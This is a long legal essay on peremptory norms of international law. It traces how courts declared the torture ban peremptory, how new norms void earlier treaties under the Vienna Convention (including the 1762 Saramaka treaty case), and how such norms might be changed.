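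The prohibition of conquest looks firmer than the wider ban on force. The clearest recent exception came in 2019, when the United States recognized Israeli sovereignty over the Golan Heights, which Israel had captured from Syria in 1967. Almost no other government has followed. Donald Trump had refused to rule out taking Greenland from Denmark by force, but in January 2026, after European governments objected, he said he would not do so. Russia claims to have annexed five regions of Ukraine, but more than four years after the full-scale invasion, hardly any government apart from North Korea's recognizes them as Russian.

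## How did courts raise the ban on torture to peremptory rank?

Torture was once routine in criminal investigations in many countries. Governments renounced it in many of the same documents that banned slavery, including the Universal Declaration of 1948 and the human rights treaties that followed. In 1984 they adopted the Convention against Torture, which more than 170 states have joined. None of these texts calls the ban peremptory. That claim spread mainly through court judgments, which often relied on earlier ones.

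### Two American cases

In March 1976 Joelito Filártiga, aged seventeen, died under torture in Asunción, Paraguay. His family accused Américo Peña-Irala, a senior police official, of killing him because his father opposed the government. Peña later moved to Brooklyn. Joelito's sister Dolly found Peña there and sued him under the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that lets foreigners sue in American federal courts for wrongs that violate the law of nations.

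In *Filartiga v. Pena-Irala*, the appeals court held that international law forbids a state to torture its own citizens (Kaufman, 1980). Most of Kaufman's evidence came from states. He cited human rights treaties, a 1975 General Assembly declaration against torture that passed without dissent, and a survey that found bans in more than 55 national constitutions, including Paraguay's. The State Department also reported that, in its general experience, no government had claimed a right to torture its own people. Kaufman found that the ban was a rule of custom. He did not discuss peremptory norms, because the statute did not require the rule to be peremptory.

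Another federal appeals court went further in *Siderman de Blake v. the Republic of Argentina* (Fletcher, 1992). José Siderman said that men acting for a military governor had tortured him for a week in 1976, including with an electric cattle prod, because he was Jewish. He sued Argentina itself, so he had to overcome state immunity, the rule that one state's courts do not judge another state. His lawyers argued that a state loses its immunity when it violates a peremptory norm.

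Fletcher agreed that the ban on torture is peremptory. She relied on two American judgments, *Filártiga* and a 1988 case about aid to the *contras*, as well as four law review articles and the Restatement, an unofficial summary of the law by American lawyers. But she held that Congress had listed the exceptions to immunity in a statute, and breach of a peremptory norm was not one of them. Siderman's claim survived instead because Argentina might have waived its immunity by using American courts to persecute him. It had asked a Los Angeles court to help it serve criminal papers on him.

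### *Furundžija* and *Pinochet*

The next ruling came from the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY), which the Security Council had created to try crimes from the wars there. Anto Furundžija, a Bosnian Croat commander, interrogated detained women at a holiday cottage in Bosnia in May 1993. The International Crimes Database's *The Prosecutor v. Anto Furundžija* records that the detainees suffered rape and other sexual assaults during the interrogations. The ICTY's case summary, *The Prosecutor v. Anto Furundzija* (1998), lists among the legal questions how to define torture and when someone who takes part in it is a co-perpetrator.

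The ICTY judges could have convicted Furundžija under ordinary customary law. They had good evidence that it banned torture, since nearly every state had ratified the Geneva Conventions and none had ever claimed a right to torture in wartime. But the judges went further and held that the ban had become peremptory "because of the importance of the values it protects". Under the modern test, importance alone would not be enough. The judges also quoted Kaufman's comparison of the torturer to the pirate and the slave trader.

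They then suggested that the rank might have three consequences: other states could disregard an amnesty for torturers, any state could prosecute a torturer it found on its territory, and no time limit would apply. The tribunal convicted Furundžija as a co-perpetrator of torture, which it could have done even if the ban had been ordinary law.

Three months later, Britain's highest court, the House of Lords, had to decide whether Spain could extradite Augusto Pinochet, Chile's former military ruler, whom British police had arrested in London. In *Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis and Others, Ex Parte Pinochet* (1999), Chile's lawyers accepted that the ban on torture was peremptory, so nobody had to prove it. Lord Browne-Wilkinson, who gave the leading speech, also cited *Furundžija*.

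The court voted six to one to deny Pinochet immunity for torture. Browne-Wilkinson doubted that the ban's peremptory rank would have been enough to remove immunity before the Torture Convention came into force. He thought the decisive change was the Convention's requirement that its members prosecute or extradite torturers. The Convention also defined torture as a crime involving officials, so immunity for official acts would have defeated its purpose. Most of the charges failed because torture abroad had become a crime under British law only in September 1988. The British government later sent Pinochet home on health grounds, and he died in 2006 without a verdict.

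### *Al-Adsani* and *Belgium v. Senegal*

In 2001 the European Court of Human Rights accepted that the ban on torture was peremptory, in a case brought by Sulaiman Al-Adsani, a British-Kuwaiti national. He said that Kuwaiti officials had beaten and burned him in 1991. English courts had refused to hear his claim for damages because Kuwait had immunity, and he complained that Britain had denied him access to a court. The judges mentioned human rights treaties, but they based the ban's peremptory rank on decisions of other courts, chiefly *Furundžija* and *Pinochet*.

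The International Court of Justice stated in July 2012 that the ban on torture had become peremptory. The case arose because Belgium wanted to try Hissène Habré, a former president of Chad, and Senegal had sheltered him for two decades without prosecuting or extraditing him. The Court ruled for Belgium under the Torture Convention, so this statement was not necessary to the result. Immediately after making it, the Court held that Senegal's duty to prosecute covered only acts after June 1987, when the Convention took effect for Senegal. Habré had ruled Chad since 1982, and the ban's peremptory rank did not extend that duty to his earlier years in power.

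### How much of the chain rests on states?

| Judgment | Evidence from states | Earlier judgments it used on torture |
|---|---|---|
| *Filártiga* (1980) | Treaties, UN declarations, constitutions, diplomatic experience | A 1978 European ruling, in a footnote |
| *Siderman* (1992) | The Torture Convention, and states' denials that they torture | *Filártiga* and other American cases |
| *Furundžija* (1998) | Ratifications, and the absence of any claim to a right to torture | *Filártiga* |
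| *Pinochet* (1999) | Chile's concession, UN resolutions | *Furundžija* |
| *Al-Adsani* (2001) | Human rights treaties | *Furundžija*, *Pinochet* |
| *Belgium v. Senegal* (2012) | Treaties, a UN resolution, domestic laws, public denunciations | None in the passage on rank |

Most of the evidence in the middle column shows that custom forbids torture, but it is much weaker evidence on whether two states could agree to allow it. On that point the judges mostly cited each other or appealed to the importance of the ban. The International Court of Justice did look at what states had done, but this too was evidence of custom.

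International judgments are only a subsidiary means of identifying a peremptory norm. National judgments are a subsidiary means too, but the International Law Commission also lists them among the direct evidence of what states accept, because a national court is part of the state. *Siderman* is therefore some evidence of the American position, and *Pinochet* of the British one. *Furundžija* and *Al-Adsani* are international judgments, so they can only help to identify evidence found elsewhere.

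The best evidence in the chain is probably Chile's concession. Chile was defending its former ruler's immunity, so it had every reason to dispute the ban's peremptory rank if it thought it could. But one state is far from a very large majority. Better evidence came later, when governments adopted the courts' conclusion. In December 2017, for example, the General Assembly passed, without a vote, a resolution recalling that the prohibition of torture is a peremptory norm. Judges seem to have declared the ban peremptory before they could prove it, and states later supplied much of the missing evidence.

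### Why the rank did not defeat immunity

Al-Adsani lost his case by nine votes to eight, although the judges agreed that the ban was peremptory. Six of the dissenters reasoned in a joint opinion that a peremptory norm overrides any lower rule that conflicts with it. State immunity is a lower rule, and it was preventing a torture victim from holding the state responsible. They concluded that immunity had no legal effect in such a case and that the English courts should have heard the claim. They also rejected a distinction between criminal and civil cases, because in their view the effect of a peremptory norm depends on its rank and not on the type of proceedings.

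The majority found little relevant practice. *Furundžija* and *Pinochet* concerned the criminal liability of individuals, and the majority saw no firm basis for saying that states had given up their own immunity from civil claims over torture.

The International Court of Justice gave a more general answer in February 2012, in *Germany v. Italy*. Italian courts had allowed claims against Germany for crimes by its forces between 1943 and 1945, including the deportation of civilians to forced labour. Germany admitted the crimes but claimed immunity. The Court assumed that the rules Germany had broken were peremptory and still ruled for Germany by twelve votes to three. It held that those rules did not conflict with immunity, because they determine whether conduct is lawful, while immunity determines only whether a foreign court may hear the case. Recognizing immunity therefore does not mean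 approving the conduct. The Court relied on *Al-Adsani* and several national rulings, so courts have also followed one another in limiting the effects of peremptory rank.

The Court's distinction is logically sound. A state can obey the ban on torture and also claim immunity abroad, so the two rules conflict only if the ban includes a duty to let victims sue in foreign courts. Few governments have accepted such a duty. But the distinction is hard on people like Al-Adsani, who had little prospect of suing the Kuwaiti state in Kuwait. In 2014 Italy's Constitutional Court refused to apply the ruling in *Germany v. Italy* because the ruling left victims without the judicial protection that the Italian constitution guarantees.

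*Pinochet* suggests that a treaty is a more promising way to limit immunity. States had agreed to prosecute or extradite torturers, and that agreement restricted immunity, which the ban's peremptory rank alone probably could not have done. States could make a similar agreement about civil claims, but they have not.

### Torture is still common

Many governments torture people, so it may seem odd to call the ban on torture peremptory. UN investigators concluded in October 2024 that Russian authorities had tortured Ukrainian civilians and prisoners of war on a scale that amounted to a crime against humanity. Two months later the Assad government fell in Syria, and people walked out of prisons notorious for torture. In November 2025 the UN Committee against Torture said it had received reports of a de facto state policy of organized and widespread torture in Israel, which Israel denied. Amnesty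 International once counted reports of torture or other ill-treatment from 141 countries over five years. Nobody has a reliable worldwide figure, because most torture happens in places that outsiders cannot inspect.

The usual argument is that governments show they accept the ban on torture by denying and hiding its use. The International Court of Justice reasoned this way about the ban on force in *Nicaragua v. United States*. The ICTY applied the same reasoning to torture in *Furundžija*, noting that states normally call allegations of torture unfounded. Fletcher made the same point about peacetime, saying that all states that torture deny it.

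This is a good reason to think that custom still bans torture, but it is weaker evidence that the ban is peremptory, because governments also deny breaking ordinary rules. Governments also don't always hide torture. After gunmen attacked a Moscow concert hall in March 2024, videos circulated that appeared to show Russian security officers torturing suspects, who then came to court with visible injuries. The Kremlin's spokesman declined to comment, but Russia did not claim a legal right to torture. In 2025 it withdrew from the European treaty that allows inspectors into its prisons, but it stayed in the UN Convention against Torture.

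### The American attempt to redefine torture

A government can also admit what it did but deny that it was torture. Kaufman quoted the State Department as saying that accused states sometimes replied that the treatment was rough but was not torture. The United States gave the same reply after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

The Convention defines torture as severe physical or mental pain or suffering that officials intentionally inflict, or allow others to inflict, for a purpose such as getting information or punishing someone. The word "severe" leaves some room for argument. In 1978 the European Court of Human Rights had ruled that hooding prisoners, making them stand against a wall for hours, and depriving them of sleep and food was inhuman and degrading but not torture. The Commission's list of peremptory norms includes the ban on torture but not the ban on cruel treatment below that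 threshold. Such treatment is still unlawful, but it is less certain that the ban on it is peremptory.

In August 2002 lawyers at the US Justice Department advised that physical pain was torture only if it was as intense as the pain of a serious injury such as organ failure, and only if the interrogator specifically intended it. Knowing he would cause it was not enough. Kleinlein points out that the intent requirement let the United States argue that torture to save lives was never legally torture. He adds that Britain and Israel, among others, have combined changes to the definition with possible justifications for cruel treatment. The CIA waterboarded at least three prisoners, making them feel they were drowning, while the government maintained that it did not torture.

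Under the reasoning in *Nicaragua*, the American position confirmed the ban, since nobody in the government openly claimed a right to torture. But denying a violation can preserve a rule without preserving its scope. If other states had accepted the new definition of torture, the ban would have kept its peremptory rank while covering much less.

The redefinition did not succeed. The 2002 opinion was secret, so other governments could not have accepted it, and the Justice Department withdrew it in 2004 after it leaked. In 2006 the UN Committee against Torture told the United States to give up waterboarding and several other methods. President Barack Obama ended the CIA programme in 2009 and later said publicly that the country had tortured people. In 2014 the European Court of Human Rights held Poland responsible for helping the CIA to torture two men at a secret prison there. The definition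 that the ICTY described as generally accepted in 1998 is still the standard one. But the ban did not prevent the programme, and no American official has stood trial for authorizing it.

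## What happens to an old treaty when a new peremptory norm emerges?

Suppose that in 1985 two governments, both parties to the Vienna Convention, secretly agreed to hand suspects to each other for interrogation under torture. If the ban on torture was already peremptory that year, the agreement was void from the start under Article 53. If the ban became peremptory later, the agreement was valid until then. Under Article 64, an existing treaty that conflicts with a new peremptory norm "becomes void and terminates".

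### Void from the start, or void from now on

Articles 44 and 71 of the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) give the two cases different consequences.

| | The norm came first (Article 53) | The treaty came first (Article 64) |
|---|---|---|
| The treaty is void | From the day the parties made it | From the day the norm emerges |
| Further performance | Neither party owes any | Neither party owes any |
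| What the parties have already done | They must undo the consequences as far as possible | It stands |
| Rights and situations that arose under the treaty | They have no legal force | They survive if keeping them does not itself breach the norm |
| The harmless clauses | They fall with the rest | They can survive on three conditions |

In 1966 the International Law Commission explained that it wrote "becomes void and terminates" to make clear that a new norm has no retroactive effect. Until the norm emerges, each party can demand that the other carry out the treaty. Once it emerges, Article 71(2) releases both parties from carrying out the treaty any further, but does not cancel the rights, obligations and legal situations the treaty has already created. The parties may keep these only if keeping them "is not in itself in conflict" with the new norm.

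Article 53 is stricter about the past because the parties agreed to something that was already forbidden. However, the Commission treats the duty to undo the consequences as a duty to make best efforts. The duty covers only what the parties did in reliance on the offending clauses, even though the whole treaty is void.

A state that has gone along with a treaty for years can still challenge it for conflicting with a peremptory norm. Under Article 45, a state can lose the right to challenge a treaty for fraud or error by going along with it, but the article does not apply to conflicts with a peremptory norm.

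### Saving the rest of the treaty

Article 44(3) lets the harmless clauses of a treaty survive a new norm if three conditions hold together:

- The offending clauses are separable in their application. The parties must be able to carry out the rest without them.
- Those clauses were not an essential basis of the consent of "the other party or parties" to the treaty as a whole.
- Continued performance of the rest would not be unjust. The Commission says this depends on the balance of rights and duties between the parties and, where relevant, on the effects on others.

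If any condition for separation fails, the whole treaty ends. Article 44(5) rules out separation in Article 53 cases, so the partial remedy that Finland proposed at Vienna in 1968 is available only when a treaty conflicts with a new norm.

### Who decides that the treaty is void?

Article 64 reads as if the treaty ended by itself. But a government cannot simply announce that a new norm has emerged and stop performing. Articles 65 to 67 require it to take these steps:

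1. It notifies the other parties in writing of its claim, its reasons and what it proposes to do.
2. It waits at least three months, except in cases of special urgency. If nobody objects, it can go ahead by sending the other parties a formal declaration.
3. If another party objects, they look for a solution by negotiation, mediation or other peaceful means.
4. If they have found none twelve months after the objection, any party to the dispute can take it to the International Court of Justice, unless they all agree on arbitration.

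Governments that had doubts obtained the last step at Vienna as a safeguard, in return for accepting an undefined rule. A state that has never given notice keeps its defence, because it can still give notice when another party demands that it perform the treaty.

A state would presumably not have to keep returning escaped slaves during the fifteen months it spent arguing about the treaty, since the ban on slavery binds it independently of the treaty, and a treaty obligation does not excuse breaching a peremptory norm. The procedure makes more sense as a check on cancelling the treaty's other provisions.

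The right to go to the Court leaves out many states. The Vienna Convention has 119 parties, not including France or the United States, and some parties have opted out of the Court's role by reservation. States outside the Convention are not bound by that part of the procedure as custom either. For this reason, the International Court of Justice refused to let the Democratic Republic of the Congo rely on Article 66 in its 2006 case against Rwanda.

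The Commission's 2022 conclusions recommend a similar procedure to all states. If the objecting state offers to go to the Court, or to another body that can give a binding decision, the state that wants to end the treaty should wait for the result. If the objecting state makes no such offer within twelve months, the other state need not wait, although its claim may still be wrong in law. This puts some pressure on the objecting state to accept a binding decision, which is probably the most a recommendation can do.

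### The Saramaka treaty in court

The best-known ruling on a treaty and a later peremptory norm is the Inter-American Court of Human Rights' judgment in *Aloeboetoe et al. v. Suriname* (1993). The case arose from a massacre on 31 December 1987, when Surinamese soldiers beat more than twenty unarmed Saramaka men they suspected of being rebels. The soldiers drove seven of the men away, ordered them to dig and killed six. The seventh escaped with a bullet wound but later died in hospital.

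Suriname accepted responsibility in 1991, so the Court only had to decide on compensation, which required identifying the victims' heirs. Suriname wanted its own civil law to apply. The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights, which had brought the case, argued for Saramaka custom, under which men often had more than one wife. It said that a treaty of 19 September 1762 had given the Saramaka the right to live by their own laws. It also claimed two million Surinamese florins for the community as a whole.

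In paragraph 57, the judges declined to decide whether the agreement was an international treaty. Even if it was, they said, it "would today be null and void" because it contradicted *jus cogens superveniens*, a peremptory norm that emerges after a treaty. Under the agreement, the governor would pay the Saramaka 10 to 50 florins for each escaped slave they returned, depending on the distance. It also let them sell other prisoners to the Dutch as slaves. The judges concluded that nobody could invoke such a treaty before an international human rights court.

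Because of this conditional wording, the Court never held that a treaty had ended. It gave no date for the new norm and did not discuss acquired rights or separability. It also seems to have raised the point itself, since Suriname had argued only that Saramaka custom should not be binding.

The Vienna Convention could not have applied directly in any case. Article 4 limits it to treaties that states make after the Convention enters into force for them, which first happened in 1980. Article 3 excludes agreements with parties that are not states, though it does not deny those agreements legal force. The Court would have needed an equivalent rule of customary law, but it did not identify one.

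### Could the self-government clauses have survived?

Arends and van den Berg, in *The Saramaka Peace Treaty in Sranan*, translate the version that the Dutch envoy read aloud in Sranan, a creole language of the colony. Several of its fifteen clauses concern slavery. The Saramaka had to return runaways (clause 5), never shelter them (6) and help to hunt them when the governor asked (7). They could sell people they captured in battle for refusing the peace (13). If they could not hand over the men who had helped to kill earlier Dutch envoys, they had to keep those men as slaves (15).

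Other clauses made peace (clause 1) and gave the Saramaka limited self-government. They could stay in their villages but needed the governor's permission to move (3). They had their own captains, whose names they had to report (4). Fifty people a year could come downriver to sell hammocks, cotton, wood and canoes (10), and the community could punish its own wrongdoers, even with death (11).

These clauses would easily meet the first condition for separability. After the Dutch abolished slavery in Suriname in 1863, there were no runaways to return, and the terms on villages, captains and trade did not depend on returning them.

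The second condition is harder, because the Dutch probably cared a great deal about runaways. Clause 6 treats sheltering one as breaking the peace. But Article 44 concerns the consent of the *other* party, the one not trying to end the treaty. If Suriname, as successor to the Dutch, had relied on the ban on slavery to escape the treaty, the other party would have been the Saramaka, who surely did not make peace for the sake of returning slaves. The International Law Commission's 2022 version drops the word "other" and refers to the consent of "the parties". Under that wording, the Dutch motive also counts, and the whole treaty would probably end. The Convention's wording seems better here, since it stops a government from using its predecessor's own demand to escape its promises.

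Keeping the rest of the treaty would hardly have been unjust, since the Dutch had ended slavery themselves. There was a good case for keeping the self-government clauses, and the Court should at least have considered it.

The victims' families lost little by the court's refusal. The judges used Saramaka custom anyway, because Surinamese family law did not operate in the area in practice. People there did not know it, there were few registry offices, and the Saramaka did not take family disputes to state courts. The judges departed from custom only where it conflicted with the American Convention on Human Rights, for example by treating male and female ancestors equally as heirs.

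The Saramaka as a people had more to lose. Talking Humanities (2018), a University of London blog, describes the 1762 treaty as granting them freedom and territory. The Court's remark meant they could no longer use the treaty to claim either before an international human rights court. The Court also refused the community's claim for two million florins, though on other grounds.

Meanwhile Suriname was claiming the land. According to ESCR-Net's *Case of the Saramaka People v. Suriname*, a 1980s constitution gave all untitled land to the state, and in the 1990s the government granted logging and mining concessions on Saramaka territory without consulting the community. The Saramaka complained in 2000 and won in the Inter-American Court of Human Rights' *Case of the Saramaka People v. Suriname* (2007), which relied on the right to property in the American Convention. The anthropologist Price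 (2011), who had appeared at the Court's 1992 hearing, quotes its order that Suriname recognize the Saramaka's collective title and their control of the territory under their own customary laws. The International Land Coalition (2024) found that logging and mining were still weakening that control.

Oddly, the Court's reasoning meant that the state that had inherited the slaveholders' side of the treaty could use the ban on slavery to escape its promises to the descendants of people who had fled slavery. Nobody can show that a different paragraph in 1993 would have stopped the concessions.

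### A bounty paid, a bounty owed and a person still held

Suppose that slavery in Suriname had continued, that the treaty was still in force, and that the ban on slavery became peremptory on 1 January 1970. In 1968 a Saramaka patrol returned a woman who had escaped from a plantation, and the governor paid 50 florins for her. In December 1969 the patrol returned a man, and the governor promised to pay for him in February 1970.

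The patrol keeps the 50 florins the governor paid for the woman. The payment was valid at the time, and Article 71(2) does not reopen completed transactions. If the ban had already been peremptory when the parties made the treaty, they would have had to undo the transaction as far as possible, which would presumably include returning the money.

The unpaid bounty for the man is a harder question. The patrol earned it in December, so it seems to be a right that arose before the treaty ended. But paying it in February would also be further performance, from which Article 71(2) releases the governor. The proviso probably bars payment, because a government that pays for the capture of a slave after the ban is rewarding what the ban forbids. The patrol could reply that the debt is only money for work that was lawful at the time, and that paying it enslaves nobody. That argument would be good if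 the governor owed them for food or canoes, but it is weaker for a bounty, and a court should refuse to enforce the debt.

If the woman is still on the plantation on 1 January 1970, she and the man must go free at once. The treaty helped to create their situation lawfully, but keeping them there is itself slavery. Her owner cannot rely on the treaty or on the bounty that the governor paid. But Article 71(2) gives her no remedy for the two years since her capture. Governments relied on the same limit when they rejected a legal duty to pay reparations in the 2026 debate on the slave trade.

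### When did the norm emerge?

The example depends on an assumed date for when the ban became peremptory. If that had happened in 1966, the patrol would have had no right to either bounty.

The International Law Commission says that a conflicting treaty becomes void from the moment states recognize and accept the new norm as one that permits no derogation. But that acceptance builds up over many years. Nobody keeps count of the states that have accepted the norm, and courts usually confirm that it is peremptory only afterwards, as the International Court of Justice did with the prohibition of torture in 2012.

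A court can often avoid deciding exactly when a norm emerged, because it only has to decide whether the norm existed on the day that matters to the case. In its 2019 opinion on the Chagos Archipelago, the International Court of Justice held that self-determination was already a rule of custom when Britain separated the islands from Mauritius in 1965. It did not say whether the right was peremptory, but Judge Robinson discussed that question in a separate opinion (International Court of Justice, 2019).

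This approach does not help with a treaty that states made while the norm was still gaining acceptance, such as the imaginary torture agreement of 1985. For that agreement, the choice between Articles 53 and 64 would make little practical difference, because it contains nothing worth saving. The choice would matter a great deal for a long trade treaty with one clause on handing over suspects, because the whole treaty would be void under Article 53, whereas the trade clauses might remain in force under Article 64.

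### Why are there so few cases?

The Commission notes only a handful of treaties that governments have called void, or potentially void, because of a peremptory norm. Two of its examples raise Article 53 and not Article 64:

- In 1989 Australia and Indonesia agreed in the Timor Gap Treaty to share the oil and gas under the sea near East Timor, which Indonesia had occupied. In a case that Portugal brought, Australia told the International Court of Justice that the treaty would be invalid if it conflicted with self-determination. If that right was peremptory by 1989, the treaty was void from the start. The Court never decided the point, because it could not judge Indonesia's conduct in its absence.
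- In December 1979 Roberts Owen, the US State Department's legal adviser, wrote that the Soviet Union's 1978 treaty with Afghanistan would be void if it supported the Soviet invasion. The ban on aggressive force was already peremptory by then, so this too is an Article 53 argument, though the Vienna Convention entered into force only a month after the memorandum.

The Munich Agreement of 1938, which gave Germany part of Czechoslovakia, is harder to classify. In 1963 the Netherlands told a UN committee that people had come to regard it as contrary to international public order. The ban on aggression was probably not yet peremptory in 1938, so Article 53 fits badly. Article 64 also fits badly, because Germany took the territory within days and lost it in 1945, which left little of the agreement for a new norm to terminate. A better objection is that Germany obtained the agreement by threatening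 war, which is a separate ground of invalidity under Article 52. In 1973 West Germany and Czechoslovakia agreed to treat it as void without specifying from what date, and they left in place its legal effects on individuals between 1938 and 1945. Article 71(2) would have led to a similar result.

The Commission thinks cases are rare because states seldom make treaties that conflict with peremptory norms. This explanation is convincing for Article 53 but less so for Article 64, which concerns treaties made before the norm existed.

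Timing probably matters more for those treaties. By the time a ban becomes peremptory, most governments have long since dropped any agreements that permitted the conduct. The contracts to supply Spanish America with slaves had ended two centuries before the ban on slavery became peremptory. The Convention also took effect only in 1980, and the bans on slavery, apartheid and aggression all seem to have been peremptory before then, so Article 64 itself, as opposed to a similar rule of custom, can hardly ever have applied to them. The ban on torture may be an exception.

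Courts can also avoid the question by interpretation. The Commission advises them to read a treaty consistently with peremptory norms as far as its wording allows. In 2016 the European Union's Court of Justice held that an EU trade agreement with Morocco did not cover Western Sahara, most of which Morocco controls. The court relied partly on the Sahrawi people's right of self-determination. This interpretation meant that it did not have to declare any part of the agreement void.

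## How can a norm that permits no derogation be changed?

A new peremptory norm ends existing treaties that conflict with it, but it is harder to see how a new norm could replace an existing peremptory one. Ian Sinclair, a British lawyer who had spoken for his government at Vienna, wrote in 1984 that if peremptory norms were a mystery, the process of changing them was "even more enigmatic". The International Law Commission's 2022 conclusions do not cover this process, and Tladi reports that some Commission members thought peremptory norms could not change at all.

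### Why change looks impossible

Suppose that states want to replace a peremptory ban with a narrower one, so that some of the forbidden conduct becomes lawful. There is a simple argument that they cannot:

1. Only a later norm that is also peremptory can modify a peremptory norm.
2. A norm must first be part of general international law before states can make it peremptory.
3. While the old norm stands, no conflicting rule can become part of general international law, because conflicting treaties are void and conflicting custom does not form.
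4. The replacement therefore can never get started.

All three premises have good authority. For the first, the International Law Commission wrote in 1966 that peremptory norms "may be changed only by another rule of the same character". The second comes from the two-step test for identifying these norms. The third combines Article 53 with the Commission's Conclusion 14, under which a customary rule "does not come into existence" if it would conflict with a peremptory norm, even when states follow the practice and accept it as law. Yet both Article 53 and Conclusion 14 allow peremptory norms to be modified.

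The argument applies only to changes that conflict with the old norm, and states can widen a ban without contradicting it. Johnston's (2022) thesis on how the law on the use of force can change, *The impact of the coexistence of multiple norms from different sources*, gives real examples of a peremptory ban widening but only hypothetical examples of one narrowing.

### Derogation by some and modification by all

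The most common reply is that derogation by some states differs from modification by all of them, so the third premise is too broad. Two governments cannot make a valid treaty to trade in slaves, but that does not mean the whole community of states is bound forever by what it once accepted.

This account sensibly explains the rule's purpose, but not how a peremptory norm changes. Conclusion 14 blocks conflicting custom in general, not just private arrangements between a few states. The Commission's commentary also fails to separate derogation from modification when it says that custom can "derogate from, and thus modify" a peremptory norm only if the custom is itself peremptory. So we still need to know when a growing practice stops being a failed opt-out and becomes a new rule for everyone.

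### Practice and rank at the same moment

In its commentary on Conclusion 14, the Commission answers that when the new norm emerges, states must accept a practice as law and the international community must "at the same time" accept it as peremptory. Contrary to the second premise, the new rule does not first exist as ordinary custom, so there is no period in which the old norm could block it.

According to the commentary, a norm can also be modified when states come to accept an existing customary rule as peremptory. This can widen a ban, but it cannot work for a rule that conflicts with the old norm, because Conclusion 14 also provides that such a rule ceased to exist when the old norm emerged.

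Johnston argues that new practice can develop even though the old norm forbids it. A state that breaks a ban is not derogating from it, because a breach is not a claim to change the law. The conduct is unlawful but can still count as practice. A government's statement that the law has changed is not void either, although it has no effect until enough other governments agree.

Johnston thinks the evidence of agreement has to be explicit. With ordinary custom, lawyers often infer from a state's conduct, or from its silence about other states' conduct, that it accepts a new rule. She argues that they should not do this with a peremptory ban, because it is natural to assume that a state breaking such a ban knows it is breaking the law.

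If states add an exception to the ban on force, the new peremptory norm has to be the narrower ban, not the exception by itself. If the exception were itself peremptory, states would have to accept that no treaty could ever forbid them to use it, which nobody proposes.

### Ross and Hart on self-amendment

Alf Ross, a Danish legal philosopher, raised a similar puzzle about constitutions, most fully in a 1969 article. Section 88 of Denmark's constitution sets out how to amend the constitution. Suppose that Danes follow section 88 to replace it with an easier procedure. They start from the premise that only the section 88 procedure can change the constitution, and conclude that another procedure can. Ross objected that a valid argument cannot have a conclusion that contradicts its premise. His solution was to assume an unwritten norm requiring people to obey the authority set up by section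 88 until that authority names a successor.

The English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart answered an earlier version of the puzzle in 1964. He said the old and new procedures do not contradict each other because they apply at different times. The old one is valid until people use it to adopt the new one, and the new one is valid afterwards.

Hart's answer also removes the contradiction for peremptory norms, because the old ban applies until states accept the narrower one. But it does not resolve the difficulty that states have to break a peremptory ban to build a new custom against it, whereas Danes who amend section 88 act lawfully at every step.

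Others besides Italy have found Article 53 circular. Linderfalk (2011) replies in *The Creation of Jus Cogens* that the article explains what it is for a peremptory norm to exist, not how states create one, which they do through the ordinary processes of custom. This answers the charge of circularity but makes the puzzle about change more pressing, because the old norm blocks those same processes.

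### A treaty that makes itself valid

In 1966 the Commission expected states to change peremptory norms mainly through general multilateral treaties, but it now considers custom the more likely route. One obvious objection to a treaty is that it would conflict with the old norm when states concluded it, and would therefore be void.

Johnston argues that a treaty can change a peremptory norm if a very large majority of states conclude it. By agreeing to permit what the norm forbids, these states show that they no longer regard it as one that permits no derogation. The norm changes at that moment, so the treaty does not conflict with it. If only thirty states conclude the same treaty, it is void.

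The logic is sound, but governments usually take many years to negotiate, sign and ratify a treaty. A treaty to change a peremptory norm would still be void after the first thirty ratifications, unless its text delayed entry into force until a very large majority of states had joined. Its drafters would be wise to include that condition.

### Can a peremptory norm simply lapse?

States might also stop regarding a norm as peremptory without adopting a new peremptory norm to replace it. Kleinlein thinks Article 53 probably allows this, because "modified" can mean changed without also meaning extinguished. The ban would remain as ordinary custom, which states could replace in the usual way.

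It is much less clear how many states would have to change their minds. Suppose that all 193 UN members accept a norm as peremptory, and that 150 is the smallest number that counts as a very large majority. Kleinlein gives no figures, but on his account a norm loses its rank when it no longer meets the definition. That would happen once 44 states withdrew their acceptance, leaving 149. Johnston requires a very large majority to accept that derogation is now possible, so 150 states would have to change their minds.

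The wording of Article 53 supports Kleinlein, because its test is whether the international community accepts the norm now. But his reading would allow fewer than a quarter of the world's states to end the peremptory status of the ban on torture, and few governments would probably agree to that. No court has had to choose between the two readings.

### Changing the meaning and keeping the norm

Governments can avoid the question of how to change a norm by claiming that it never covered their conduct. Kleinlein points out that Article 53 restricts formal changes to the law but does not directly restrict interpretation. The United States used this method when it tried to redefine torture.

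How far interpretation can go depends on how much detail the peremptory norm contains. Johnston illustrates this with the Security Council's voting rules. The UN Charter requires the "concurring votes" of the five permanent members, but for decades the Council has not counted abstentions as vetoes. It can therefore authorize force where the original text would have prevented it. Johnston infers that the peremptory norm bans force that the Charter does not validly authorize, whatever the Charter's procedure, so a change in procedure does not change the norm.

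She supports this by saying that the UN's 132 members in 1971 fell far short of the very large majority needed to modify a peremptory norm. That seems wrong, because most of the world's states were members by then. But her inference does not depend on this claim, since there is little sign that governments thought they were changing a peremptory norm when they accepted the practice on abstentions.

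### What if 150 states accepted a new exception?

If 150 of the 193 UN members came to believe that states may use force to stop a genocide without Security Council authorization, they would make up 78 percent of the membership. That might be a very large majority, but it would hardly be representative if the other 43 included most of Africa or Latin America. This example assumes that the majority is large and representative enough.

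| Route | What the 150 states would have to do | What they would risk in the meantime |
|---|---|---|
| New custom | Build up a practice of such interventions, and state explicitly that a narrower peremptory ban has replaced the old one | The early interventions are breaches of the ban |
| General treaty | Conclude a treaty that permits the interventions | If too few join, the treaty is void and gives no defence to a state that relies on it |
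| Withdrawal of acceptance | Declare that states may now contract out of the ban for this purpose, and then make agreements that do so | The declarations are lawful, but agreements made too early are void |
| Reinterpretation | Agree that the ban does not cover force used to stop a genocide | If other states reject this reading, the interventions are breaches |

The risks come mostly from acting rather than talking. Johnston notes that a state does not incur responsibility just by concluding a void treaty. But if it then sends troops in reliance on the treaty, it breaches the ban on force. Under the Commission's conclusions, any other state could hold it responsible, and it could not plead necessity or any other general excuse for an unlawful act. If the breach were serious, meaning gross or systematic, other states would have to cooperate to end it by lawful means, and they could not recognize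 the resulting situation as lawful or help maintain it. These duties would make it awkward for friendly governments to show support.

Under the intertemporal rule, the first states to intervene would also stay in breach even if the law later changed in their favour. Other governments might choose not to pursue them, but that would be a political decision.

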